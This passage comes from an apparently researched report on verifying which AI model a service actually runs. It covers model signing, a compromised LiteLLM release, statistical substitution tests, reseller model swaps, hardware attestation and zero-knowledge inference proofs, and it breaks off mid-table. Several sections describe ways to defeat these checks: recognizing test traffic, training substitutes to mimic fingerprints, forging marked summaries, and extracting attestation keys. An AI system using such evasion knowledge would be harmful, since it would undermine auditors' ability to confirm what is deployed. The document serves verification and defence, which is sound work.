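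CoSAI describes three levels of maturity. At the first, a developer signs finished models. At the second, signatures link each model to the ones it came from. At the third, a company can use structured records of training, properties and compliance to decide automatically which models it will run. NVIDIA's signatures clearly meet the first level. CoSAI expects suppliers and customers to be at different levels for some time, so a company that wants full records will often have to accept models with only a basic signature or none.

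It is less clear whether Kaggle and Hugging Face use model signing. When Sigstore announced the first stable version of the signing tool in 2025, it said the tool made integration with both possible. A hub could check signatures when developers upload models, or it could sign unsigned models itself. The second option is much weaker because the hub's signature would show only which files it received. If an attacker had altered the model before the upload, the hub would sign the altered version.

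Hugging Face lets developers sign the changes they make to a model's page with their own keys, and it displays the hashes of large files. These features help a careful user, but they don't provide a single signature over the complete model. Tan and colleagues found in 2026 that developers rarely attach claims to a model's exact hash, which suggests that signing is still far from routine outside NVIDIA's catalog.

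### The signed LiteLLM release

The malicious version of LiteLLM that appeared on October 21, 2026 is a good test of these tools because the company had adopted several of them after the March attack. LiteLLM had said it was adding SLSA provenance so that users could "independently verify that a release came from us". Dholakia and Jaff wanted this verification to work even if someone stole the company's publishing credentials. By October, LiteLLM also had a separate repository for its release process, according to *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격*.

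But the October attacker made LiteLLM's own pipeline build the malicious release from a lookalike repository, so a signature could correctly show that the release came from LiteLLM. Anyone who checked the signature on a Docker image would have found that the right signer had signed exactly those files.

Cornelißen (2026) writes in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* that the release's signature and origin both looked correct. But it isn't established which repository the build record named, so it's unclear whether comparing that repository with the expected one would have exposed the attack.

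If the record named the repository that supplied the code, it would have listed "Berri-AI/litellm" instead of "BerriAI/litellm". A program comparing the two names would have rejected the release, though a person could easily have missed the hyphen.

If the record named only the repository that ran the release process, the check would have passed, because that repository belonged to LiteLLM. The Python registry's attestations work this way, identifying the repository and procedure that uploaded a package. SLSA's rules would also permit such a record, because the pipeline fetched the source code during the build. That makes the code a dependency, and SLSA doesn't require the list of dependencies to be complete. Keeping the release process in its own repository was a sensible way to limit access, but it may have made the record less informative.

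A stricter verifier would check both repositories and the exact revision of each. The source track could also help. The attacker used the owner's account to turn off a restriction before changing the release settings, so the revision with those changes hadn't gone through LiteLLM's normal approval. A verifier that accepted only properly approved revisions would have rejected it, as long as the attacker couldn't also use the owner's account to issue the approval record.

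Comparing the contents did expose the problem. The security company SafeDep compared every file in the release's source archive with LiteLLM's public code (Singh, 2026, *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*). The archive matched a revision from 08:50 UTC that morning except for five edited files. Four of the edits were harmless and also appear in genuine releases. The fifth added a single line that brought in malicious files the public repository had never contained.

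The release didn't match its own version label either. The label v1.107.0 in the public repository pointed to a revision from 06:59 that was already marked as version 1.108.0. An automated comparison could have detected both discrepancies within minutes of publication, but it would have needed to ignore the four harmless edits. Otherwise it would raise an alarm at every genuine release, and people would soon stop paying attention.

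Users had a simpler protection that didn't depend on LiteLLM's signature. Cornelißen recommends installing a specific version whose hash the user has already recorded, and waiting a few days before adopting a new one. Someone who had recorded the hash of version 1.106.2 and kept installing that version would have kept getting the same safe files. LiteLLM had locked its version labels on Docker Hub, but names such as "latest" are supposed to move, and they pointed to the malicious image for about two and a half hours. Waiting also delays urgent security fixes, and LiteLLM was trying to get customers to install one that month.

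When LiteLLM replaced its signing key after the attack, users needed a way to confirm that the new key was really the company's, because LiteLLM had introduced it through the same GitHub organization that the attacker had just controlled. On October 30, a week after the replacement, LiteLLM added the new key's fingerprint, a short value that identifies it, to its incident report and noted that GitHub now showed the change as verified. Publishing the fingerprint in a second place helps only if an attacker doesn't control both places, so a company should ideally arrange this before an emergency.

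### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature doesn't show that the signed files are safe. SLSA explicitly doesn't cover organizations that produce malicious software on purpose, and it doesn't measure code quality. A developer could therefore properly sign and document a version of a model that has lost most of its refusals through quantization.

A signature also doesn't show that anyone evaluated the model. A release program can sign Larch's files as soon as they exist, before the safety team has run any tests. A company can set its pipeline to sign files only after it has a test result for the same hash, but outsiders can't tell from the signature whether the company has done this. They would also need the signed evaluation result.

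Attackers can also exploit old signatures. Suppose Larch's developer discovers that version 1 gives dangerous answers in one language and releases version 2. Version 1 still has a valid signature, so an attacker who controls a download site could keep offering it to users, and every check of its files would pass. To prevent this, the user's software needs a current list of approved versions as well as the developer's identity.

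For a hosted model, a signature on a stored file doesn't show which file the server has loaded or which system prompt it uses. Customers would need proof from the running service, which neither OMS nor SLSA provides.

All of these records also depend on the cryptography behind them, so developers must be able to replace a signing scheme if someone finds a weakness in it. OMS makes this fairly easy because it stores the signature in a separate file, so a developer can issue a new signature without changing the model.

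## Can outsiders tell whether the served model is the tested one?

An outsider can often catch a host that serves a completely different model from the one it advertises, and the test may cost only a few dollars. It's harder to detect a copy of the right model with rounded weights, or a substitute that answers only some requests. Nobody can prove from answers alone that a service is running the exact system that someone evaluated.

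### Labels from the provider

The most detailed label available has been OpenAI's system_fingerprint, a code that one of its APIs returns with each answer. OpenAI says the code identifies the configuration that handled the request, and it advises developers to treat a new code as a sign of change. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these codes between March 11 and May 10, 2026, by repeatedly sending the same prompt from one account at temperature 0 with a fixed random seed. Any variation in the codes therefore had to come from OpenAI's side.

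| Model name requested | Different codes | Share of the commonest code |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 37 | 18.8% |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 77 | 14.8% |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 129 | 10.2% |
| gpt-4o | 137 | 10.4% |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 163 | 8.4% |
| gpt-4.1 | 223 | 7.2% |

Even the most stable dated snapshot returned 37 different codes in two months. If serving software and hardware count as part of the system, none of these names refers to a single system, so a safety claim about any of them is, strictly speaking, not tied to one specific system.

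The codes do carry some information. The alias gpt-4o shared 121 codes with the August 2024 snapshot, or 94% of that snapshot's codes, and according to OpenAI's documentation the alias pointed to that snapshot. The May and November snapshots shared no codes with any other model name. A developer who suddenly saw only new codes would therefore have good reason to investigate.

But outsiders can't tell from the codes whether the model's behavior changed. OpenAI doesn't publish what goes into them, so the 223 codes for gpt-4.1 might represent 223 harmless combinations of hardware and software. A constant code wouldn't prove much either, because OpenAI generates it and outsiders can't check it. OpenAI now marks the field containing the code as deprecated and leaves it out of its newer interface.

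Labels from a third-party host deserve even less trust, since the host can return whatever model name the customer requested. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Chinese company Tencent, keeps such labels as evidence but doesn't assume they are true. The tests described below use only the answers, so a forged name doesn't help a host pass.

### Comparing two sets of answers

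One answer rarely identifies a model, because most services pick words partly at random, so the same model can answer a question in many ways. A tester therefore sends the same prompts many times to both the service and a trusted reference, such as the developer's published weights running on the tester's own computer. The tester checks whether a single model could plausibly have produced both sets of answers.

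Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a standard statistical test. Let S be the average number of positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. The test statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy, is

D = S(reference, reference) + S(service, service) − 2 × S(reference, service)

For example, suppose two reference answers agree in 30 of 50 positions on average, two answers from the service agree in 34, and a reference answer agrees with one from the service in 28. Then D is 30 + 34 − 2 × 28, or 8. If both sets came from the same model, D would be close to zero. To find out whether 8 is surprisingly large, the tester can shuffle all the answers into two random groups, recompute D, and repeat this many times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a D as large as the real one, the tester concludes that the models differ.

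With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test detected altered versions of five open models at a median rate of 77.4%. The alterations included 8-bit and 4-bit quantization and a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern in the text). The test was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones, though few users would care about that difference. It detected nearly every swap between unrelated models but only about three-quarters of swaps between closely related Llama models.

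Gao, Liang and Guestrin then tested 31 commercial services from nine companies in the summer of 2024, all offering Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that didn't match Meta's weights at either 16 or 32 bits. Perplexity failed every test. Its version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was, which suggests more than a rounding difference. Together AI, which Liang co-founded, passed every test. The researchers disclose that connection and say they told none of the tested companies about the study before publishing it.

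These results are more than two years old, so they are weak evidence about the same companies today. They also don't show why a service failed, because D is large whether the host quantized the model, added a watermark, applied a sampling setting wrongly or served a different model.

### How many queries a test needs

A host may divert only some requests to a cheaper model, so that most of a tester's queries are still answered by the advertised one. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) presents a test for this case, called IRIS, in which the tester asks the service for random digits or coin flips. Language models produce biased strings when asked for random ones, and the biases differ between models, so a program trained on labeled examples can learn which strings are unusual for the advertised model.

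If one such string is enough to raise the alarm, the number of queries needed is

m = ln(1/δ) / (ε × q)

Here δ is the acceptable chance of missing the diversion, ε is the share of requests that the host diverts, and q is the chance that a diverted answer is recognizable. Suppose the host diverts 10% of requests, 30% of diverted answers are recognizable, and the tester accepts a 5% chance of a miss. Each query then has a 3% chance of revealing the diversion. Since ln(1/0.05) is about 3.0, the tester needs 3.0/0.03, or about 100 queries.

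This budget works only if the genuine model almost never produces a suspicious string. To keep false alarms below 5% over 100 queries, at most one genuine answer in 2,000 can look suspicious. Confirming a rate that low would take about 6,000 answers from the reference, none of them suspicious, so the tester does most of the work before contacting the host. If genuine answers look suspicious more often, the tester has to count the suspicious answers from both the reference and the host and compare the rates. In the hardest cases, the number of queries then grows with 1/ε², so halving the diverted share ε quadruples the number of queries needed.

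The formula also shows why small faults can last. Anthropic's routing error in August 2025 at first affected 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4. Even if 30% of the misrouted answers had been recognizable, an outsider would have needed about 1,250 queries to be 95% sure of seeing one. When the error peaked at 16% of requests, 63 queries would have been enough. The number of queries actually needed was probably much higher in both cases, because the misrouted requests still went to Claude, which made the answers harder to recognize.

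Zhang, Zhang and Qin tested IRIS on 17 commercial and open models, mixing real answers from two models to imitate a host that diverts some requests to another model. With 80 queries and 30% of requests diverted, IRIS detected the diversion 85% of the time on average and raised false alarms 1.7% of the time. It also estimated the diverted share to within about 4 percentage points. When the substitute was a model new to IRIS, the detection rate fell only to 78%.

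These averages cover 218 of the 272 pairs of models. Zhang, Zhang and Qin excluded the other 54, in which the two models' answers were too similar, often because the models came from the same family. This gap matters because a smaller model from the advertised model's family is an obvious choice for a host that wants to save money without anyone noticing.

### Detecting lower precision

Customers can allow for quantization if the host discloses it, but few hosts do.

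*Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) compared 19 services that run OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. It scored each from 0 to 100 on how closely its word probabilities matched those of a reference service. The 13 services it classed as 16-bit averaged 99.7, and the six it classed as 8-bit averaged 92.1. The 8-bit group also scored 9 points lower on a hard mathematics test.

This was not much of a test of whether the method can expose hidden quantization, because many of the 8-bit services had names such as "Turbo" or "FP8". The apparently clean gap between the groups may also reflect something other than precision if the classification is wrong. *Token Arena* counts Together AI's standard version as 16-bit, but Abraham and Bucknall found that Together AI lists this model in a 4-bit format.

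Wu and colleagues tested one DeepSeek model through DeepSeek's own service and six other hosts. They sent each host 600 requests for one-token replies, repeating 12 prompts, and compared the frequency of each reply with the probabilities from DeepSeek. A second check of DeepSeek's own service found no difference. All six other hosts differed from it by more than chance could plausibly explain, and the largest gap was almost five times the smallest.

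It's unclear how much this matters to customers. The size of a host's gap had little to do with its score on a test of graduate-level science. The host DigitalOcean had the most extreme deviations in long outputs, and on a test of command-line work its success rate fell from 82.6% on the quarter of tasks that required the least from the model to 13.6% on the quarter that required the most. Wu and colleagues rightly call the connection exploratory, since long tasks are harder on any host and DigitalOcean's disadvantage didn't grow steadily with length.

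A willing provider can make its models easier to identify. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system for this called SUMMARK. An auditor secretly chooses a set of words for each model, and a small add-on makes the model favor those words in the reasoning summaries that users see. The auditor later checks whether a summary contains enough of the expected model's words. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, SUMMARK caught an average of at least 97.5% of model swaps in each of three subject areas, and 87.4% for the hardest pair of models.

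It detected a quantized version of the right model less consistently. The table gives the lowest and highest detection rates across the three areas, again at a 1% false alarm rate.

| Model | 8-bit version detected | 4-bit version detected |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 91.6% to 99.9% | 96.8% to 99.9% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 3.6% to 44.5% | 34.2% to 78.6% |
| Qwen 3B | 94.6% to 99.1% | 99.5% to 99.7% |
| Qwen 7B | 95.3% to 99.1% | 98.1% to 100% |

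For the smallest model, the auditor would have missed most 8-bit versions. SUMMARK can also fail against deliberate forgery. In the worst case, a substitute trained to imitate the marked summaries passed as the claimed model 62.9% of the time. If a provider uses separate programs to write the summary and the answer, a genuine summary doesn't show which model wrote the answer.

### Resellers that serve other models

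The strongest evidence of outright substitution concerns unofficial resellers. They sell access to models such as GPT-5 at a discount or in countries where the developer doesn't offer it, and they don't say where their answers come from. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 17 of these services in the code behind 187 academic papers, 116 of which had passed peer review. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17.

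Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tested eight models at each of three popular resellers. They used LLMmap, a program that sends a model a set of revealing questions and picks the closest match from a list of known models. In 11 of the 24 cases, the closest match was a different model from the one the reseller claimed to sell.

| Model on sale | Closest match at reseller A | Reseller E | Reseller H |
|---|---|---|---|
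| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Same | Qwen2.5-7B |
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | GLM-4-9B | Same |
| GPT-5-mini | Same | Same | GPT-5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Same |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Same | Same | Same |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Same | Same | Same |
| DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | Same | Gemma-2-9B |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | Same | DeepSeek-Chat |

Some mismatches are more suspicious than others. A reseller that charges for GPT-5 but serves GLM-4-9B, a small open model, would save a lot of money. A reseller would gain nothing by serving GPT-5 to people who paid for GPT-5-mini, so that result may come from mistaking one GPT-5 model for another. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues say that a match is evidence of which model is behind a service, but not proof, and that it doesn't establish the seller's intent.

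They also checked their tools on six services of their own, three that served the claimed model and three that served a known substitute. LLMmap wrongly flagged the claimed model as a substitute 3% of the time and missed a substitute 5% of the time. Model Equality Testing had a similar false-alarm rate, 4.67%, but missed 18.67% of substitutes. Its highest miss rate was 21%, when Gemini 2.5 Flash replaced Gemini 2.0 Flash.

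A matching fingerprint doesn't guarantee normal performance. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash had the right fingerprint, yet they answered only about 37% of a set of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 83.82% for Google's own service. The study doesn't establish the cause. A substitute model can also score nearly as well as the original on a well-known test. On graduate-level science questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 42.93% and the GPT-4o-mini it apparently replaced scored 44.61%. The difference was obvious only in competition mathematics, where Qwen scored 3.33% and GPT-4o-mini 14.44%.

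Safety researchers who test a model through a reseller may attribute the reseller's answers to the official model. Under one jailbreak method, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had a harmfulness score of 0.90 out of 1, while the resellers' versions scored about 0.67. A researcher who used a reseller would have concluded that the official model was safer than it was.

Gateways, which offer many companies' models through one interface, can also change a service without replacing the model. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) lists shortened prompts, shortened answers and inaccurate bills among the hidden behaviors to check for. A gateway that cuts off long documents could pass every test in this section that uses short prompts.

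### A developer's check on its hosts

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the open Kimi models, has a reason to care how other companies run them, since users may blame the model for a host's mistakes. The company's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes how users began reporting odd test scores after K2 Thinking was released. Wrong sampling settings caused many of these scores. Moonshot then compared its own service with various hosts and found widespread differences.

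Moonshot AI responded with the Kimi Vendor Verifier, released with its K2.6 model. The verifier first checks that a host enforces the right sampling settings. The remaining five checks cover reading text in images, handling varied images, long mathematical answers, requests to outside tools, and programming. Each targets a particular kind of fault. For example, long answers can reveal memory bugs and quantization damage that short ones may not. A full run took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each.

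Unlike the statistical tests, the verifier measures whether the model works properly, so a host with harmless rounding differences can pass. A failed check also gives the host's engineers a better idea of where to look. Moonshot gives hosts early access to new models so they can find problems before customers do, and it plans to rank hosts publicly. The ranking could be a strong incentive, although Moonshot competes with the companies it would rank.

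None of the six checks measures refusals of harmful requests. A host could serve a quantized Kimi that had become easier to misuse and still pass them all. Developers could add a set of harmful and harmless requests to the checks with fairly little extra work, since they already run such tests before release.

### Providers that recognize the test

The main objection to all these methods is that a provider may be able to recognize test requests, answer them faithfully, and treat other requests differently. Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that no prompt-based test can catch a provider that has tuned its system to pass it. IRIS also cites work showing that developers can train a weaker model to imitate a stronger one's answers to fingerprinting questions.

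Testers could keep their questions secret and change them often. Wu and colleagues think this only delays the problem, because questions can leak, and a provider may recognize a type of question even if it has never seen the exact wording. Requests for random digits, for example, are informative but unusual enough to be fairly easy to recognize.

A better response is to make tests look like ordinary use. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest that testers vary their accounts, locations and patterns of use. Gao, Liang and Guestrin designed their test so that customers could run it on their own tasks. A provider would struggle to tell thousands of such customers from everyone else, and if it couldn't, it would have to serve the right model to nearly everybody or risk getting caught. But ordinary prompts often reveal less about a model than specially designed ones, so testers need more of them.

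How much the objection matters depends on the suspected problem. A host that has misconfigured its sampling settings isn't trying to hide anything, so a public test will work. The resellers that apparently sold GLM-4-9B as GPT-5 didn't evade a published fingerprinting program either. But if a provider is capable and has a strong motive to deceive, passing a behavioral test is weak evidence that it serves the tested model. Stronger evidence would have to come from inside the service. For example, the provider could compute a proof along with each answer.

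### Ordinary noise and missing references

Honest services also differ. Servers process several customers' requests in one batch, and the batch size can slightly change the rounding, which sometimes switches the output between two almost equally likely words. Different chips and serving programs have similar effects. When Zhang, Zhang and Qin ran IRIS on one open model at several hosts, it distinguished 14 of 15 pairs of hosts. They attribute this to real differences in quantization and low-level software, but a test that distinguishes nearly every pair isn't much use for deciding which host is cheating.

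A tester can reduce this problem by measuring how much the reference's own answers vary. *KBF* (2026) does this with questions about obscure facts at the edge of a model's knowledge, where even its wrong answers tend to repeat. It flags a service only when the service departs from those answers more than the reference usually does. The method needs a representative reference. A reference that always runs on one machine will vary less than a large service that uses several kinds of chip, so honest services may fail the test.

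Repeated requests may also be less independent than the statistical test requires. If a service sends all of a tester's requests to the same server, 600 answers may contain little information about its other servers, and the calculated error rates will then be too low. Spreading the requests over several days and accounts helps and also makes the test harder to recognize.

Outsiders may have no trusted reference for a closed model. They can't run Claude or GPT-6 Astra on their own computers, so they can only compare a reseller or cloud host with the developer's own service. If they doubt the developer's service itself, they can compare its current answers with its earlier ones. This can reveal, for example, that something changed in September, but it can't show that the August version was the one described in the system card.

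An auditor with access before launch could do better by saving many answers from the tested version and comparing them with the public version's. The auditor would need to use the same system prompt and settings both times. Deliberate differences, such as new classifiers, would still show up as mismatches, and the developer would have to explain them.

### Terms that restrict testing

Even a good test may break the provider's rules. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers they studied have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or could be read as restricting it. Cohere's terms explicitly prohibit use of the service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". The terms of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI restrict using their services to build competing products, and a company might apply such a clause to a rival's tests.

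The count of six is therefore broad. A university researcher who compares Claude with its own earlier answers isn't obviously building a competing product, but uncertainty alone can discourage people who can't risk a legal dispute or the loss of their account. In July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under its clause, and news reports mentioned benchmarking among its concerns. Together AI, a host, also prohibits "competitive analysis or benchmarking".

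Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for people who test models in good faith for research, auditing or regulation. Testers would have to publish their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider within a set period. The rule should let testers give notice afterward, because a dishonest provider with advance notice could serve the tested model only during the test. The ban on commercial purposes could also exclude the customers whose test traffic would look most natural and who have the most direct interest in getting the model they pay for.

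## Can hardware or cryptographic proofs tie an answer to the tested model?

A cooperating provider can offer much stronger evidence than black-box tests can. Its processors can sign a record of the software and weights they loaded, or it can compute a mathematical proof that particular weights produced an answer. The record or proof covers only the parts of the service that the provider includes in it.

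### Remote attestation step by step

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that even the machine's administrator isn't supposed to be able to read or alter. Remote attestation lets someone elsewhere check what is running inside it. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes the basic tool, a report that combines a hash of the loaded code and settings, called a measurement, with a random number from the person checking. The processor signs the report with a key that traces back to its manufacturer.

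For Larch, the process could go like this:

1. Testers evaluate Larch and publish the measurement of the serving software and the hash of the weights.
2. Later, a user's program sends the server a random number.
3. The processor measures the serving software as it starts. That software then computes the hash of the weights as it loads them.
4. The processor signs the measurement, the weights' hash, the random number and a new public key. The matching private key never leaves the protected area.
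5. The user's program checks the signature, confirms that the random number is its own, and compares both hashes with the published ones.
6. If everything matches, the program encrypts the user's question with the new key, so only that server can read it.

The random number stops a provider from reusing an old report, and the new key stops the provider from showing one server's report while sending the question to another server.

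In step 3, the hash of the weights is only as reliable as the software that computes it. A program could report the hash of the tested weights and load different ones. Somebody therefore has to inspect the program's source code and confirm that this code produces the measured file.

### What the measurement has to cover

A report on the weights alone would have missed most of the failures that companies have disclosed since 2025.

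| Part of the served system | What could change if the report leaves it out |
|---|---|
| Tokenizer and chat template | Hidden instructions could reach the model |
| Serving software and sampling settings | Faults like Anthropic's in 2025 could corrupt answers |
| System prompt | An employee could rewrite the instructions, as at xAI |
| Filters | Someone could loosen or switch off a classifier |
| Router | Another model could answer |
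| Tools and retrieved documents | The model could receive false information |

The router often sits outside the protected area. If users encrypt their questions for one attested server, an outside router can't read them or pass them to a different model. But some routers choose a model based on the question, like the classifiers that send some of Claude Fable 5's requests to Opus 4.8. Such a router also has to run inside a protected area, and the attestation report has to cover every model it can choose.

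Ristea and Mavroudis note that any change to an attested configuration produces a different report, which is the purpose of attestation but could become a burden. They saw 37 configuration codes in two months even for the steadiest of OpenAI's dated models, so a full measurement might change several times a week. Users would need a current list of approved measurements, and someone would have to test each new configuration or argue that the change doesn't matter. A provider could instead measure a small program that accepts only system prompts signed by the safety team. The measurement would stay the same when the prompt changed, but users would have to trust the team's judgment about each prompt.

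Large models also run on many chips at once. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that trusted results from a single chip may not give auditors enough information. A user would need evidence about the whole group of chips that produced the answer.

### Services that use attestation

Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in June 2024 for AI requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. Apple publishes a measurement of every software image it runs on these servers in a public log that it can't quietly edit, and it lets researchers inspect the images. A user's device sends a request only if the server's signed measurement appears in the log. To run different software, Apple would have to list it where outsiders could find it.

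In 2025 Meta described a similar service for AI features in WhatsApp, and Google described one for its Gemini models. In Google's description, a server gets the credentials it needs only after its attestation matches the company's internal reference values. This check helps against an intruder who has tampered with a server, but it gives less assurance to a user who doubts Google.

All three services are mainly designed to protect privacy. Apple promises that it doesn't keep requests after answering them and that its staff can't read them, but it could keep both promises while running a badly quantized model. A company could also prove exactly which model it runs and still store every conversation. Apple's log comes closer to guaranteeing which model is running because it commits the company to particular software. To tie an answer to the tested model, a tester would still have to publish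 results for a specific log entry, and that entry would have to cover the weights.

Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs published their own proposal in June 2025, calling it "just a sketch of our research to start a conversation". According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a security chip measures each stage of a server's startup, and a separate server releases cryptographic keys only if the measurements match. This would make it harder for an intruder to run altered software, but customers would learn little unless they could check the measurements themselves.

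### Running the evaluation in protected hardware

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran safety tests inside a trusted execution environment. The developer uploads encrypted weights and the auditor uploads an encrypted test. The protected software runs the test and publishes a signed statement that links the hashes of the model and the test to the score. Neither side sees the other's upload, so the developer can't train the model on the questions and the auditor can't copy the weights.

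When a user later asks the model a question, a protected server checks that the model's weights match the published statement. It then signs a record that links the model, the question, the answer and the test score. Unlike Apple's log, this record connects an answer directly to an evaluation.

The prototype ran a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary processors at 1.84 tokens per second, while a GPU ran the 16-bit version at 202. Producing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12, or about 48 times as much. Most of the difference came from using ordinary processors, since the protected area only roughly doubled the cost. Schnabl and colleagues think suitable GPUs could bring the total down to about five times the normal cost.

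An optional quantization step weakens the link between the test and the answer. The protected software can quantize a model, sign a statement that the smaller version came from the larger one, and then test only the smaller version. Schnabl and colleagues say the developer can deploy the larger version and treat the audit as a valid approximation. But the signed statement doesn't prove that the two versions behave alike, and quantization sometimes changes a model's refusals by tens of percentage points, so the approximation could be badly wrong.

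### Weaknesses of trusted hardware

Researchers have repeatedly broken trusted execution environments. Some attacks require only control of the server's software. In February 2025, for example, Google researchers disclosed a flaw that let an administrator load altered low-level code onto AMD processors. AMD released updates to fix the flaw, and attestation reports identify the firmware version, so a user's program can reject servers that lack the fix.

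Attacks that need physical access are harder to deal with. In October 2025, academic researchers announced TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract attestation keys from recent Intel and AMD processors. Anyone with such a key can produce a valid report for software that isn't running. The researchers showed that this also undermines the protections on NVIDIA's GPUs.

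Intel and AMD replied that these products are not designed to stop such physical attacks. NVIDIA's documentation for its H100 chip also excludes sophisticated physical attacks, according to noze. Manufacturers do sometimes fix such problems. In December 2024, AMD released new firmware to counter BadRAM, an attack that could require brief access to a server's memory.

These exclusions are reasonable for a company that rents a server and mainly fears hackers. They matter more when the person who might swap the model owns the building. A host with its own servers could spend as long as it liked on a physical attack. A developer that rents servers from a cloud company would need that company's help, which gives customers some protection. Apple owns its servers, so it takes detailed images of their components before sealing each server, and an outside observer monitors the process.

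Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on several manufacturers' hardware, so that each party can rely on the hardware it trusts. However, one compromised machine would be enough to leak the weights or the test questions.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

A zero-knowledge proof doesn't require trust in a chip manufacturer. The provider first publishes a commitment to its weights, which, like a hash, fixes them without revealing them. The provider can then prove that the committed weights produced an answer, and anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights.

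Checking billions of multiplications without repeating them sounds impossible, but random tests make it fairly cheap. Suppose a provider claims that multiplying two tables of numbers, A and B, gives C:

A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8], C = [19 22; 43 51]

The last number in C should be 50. The checker picks random numbers, say r = (1, 2), and compares A(Br) with Cr. Here Br is (17, 23), so A(Br) is (63, 143), but Cr is (63, 145), which exposes the error. Multiplying two tables with 1,000 rows and columns the usual way takes a billion multiplications, while this check takes about three million. An unlucky choice of r can let an error through, so the checker picks from a huge range of numbers. Proof systems apply related ideas to every layer of a model and use cryptography to hide the weights.

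In 2024, a system called zkLLM could prove answers from models with up to 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes each. Two much more capable systems appeared in November 2026. Anthropic built one of them, FlashProve, with researchers from several universities and companies, and introduced it in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). Solberg's *Sable* (2026) presented the other. The table combines Solberg's figures with those in Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

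| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama 4 Maverick, with 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active per token |
| Longest text proved | 16,384 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| Cost compared with ordinary serving | 41 to 50 times | 72 to 94 times |
| Size of one proof | 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens | 18.8 MB |
| Time to check a proof on one processor core or thread | 19 seconds | 21 seconds |
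| Hides the weights | No | Yes |

The two cost figures use different baselines, so they don't show which system is more efficient. Solberg puts the price of proving a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents. FlashProve handles about 110 tokens per second on one H100 and works on 24 requests at a time, so a full batch takes almost four minutes. A provider is unlikely to prove every answer at these costs. But if it proved one in 1,000, chosen at random after it had sent the answers, a 72-fold cost would add about 7% to its computing bill.

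By default, a FlashProve proof covers a single token, the model's top choice after a given text. An optional mode checks every token of a stored reply against a looser standard. Neither mode checks random sampling or detects when someone has cut a reply short. Sable covers the whole reply, including the random choices and the decision to stop. But about 20,000 Sable proofs would reveal the weights, so Solberg recommends Sable for open models.

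Both systems prove computations by a modified version of the model. Ordinary inference uses numbers with fractional parts, and their rounding can vary, so Solberg and Anthropic used exact whole-number calculations instead. On a standard collection of text, Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B made the same top choice as the 16-bit model 86.3% of the time. FlashProve's version of Llama disagreed with its 16-bit original at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another.

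The whole-number model is therefore a new artifact that needs its own safety evaluation. Solberg found that two Qwen3 models lost at most 1.7 points on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics, but those tests don't measure refusals. If a provider tested only the 16-bit model for safety and then proved answers from the whole-number one, the proofs would be valid but would show that the answers came from a model nobody had evaluated for safety.

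The proofs also leave out most of the surrounding service. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier systems prove only the model's computation, so a dishonest provider could still invent the results of a web search or another tool. Sable extends the proof to sampling, but not to filters or routers. A checker also needs the full text the model received, including the system prompt, or at least a separate commitment to it.

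Software bugs are another risk. Anthropic and its partners used the proof assistant Lean to prove that FlashProve's protocol is sound, but according to Pogorelec, they don't promise that the paper, the Lean version of the protocol and the running code all match.

### Proving only a sample of answers

*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, February 2026) describes an auditing system that requires few proofs and tolerates ordinary rounding. An auditor poses as a customer and requests a proof only after receiving the answer, so the provider can't give honest answers only to auditors.

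While answering, the server records the probabilities it gives to possible next tokens and commits to them. If the auditor requests a proof, the provider recalculates the probabilities with the full-precision model, using the same sequence of tokens, and proves how far apart the two sets are. One measure of this is the total variation distance:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the two probabilities of token i. Suppose the server gives three tokens probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the full-precision model gives them 45%, 40% and 15%. The distance is half of 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.05, or 0.15. Large distances were rare in ordinary 16-bit serving and much more common in other setups.

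| Advertised model | Distances above 0.1, 16-bit serving | 8-bit serving | Smaller model substituted |
|---|---|---|---|
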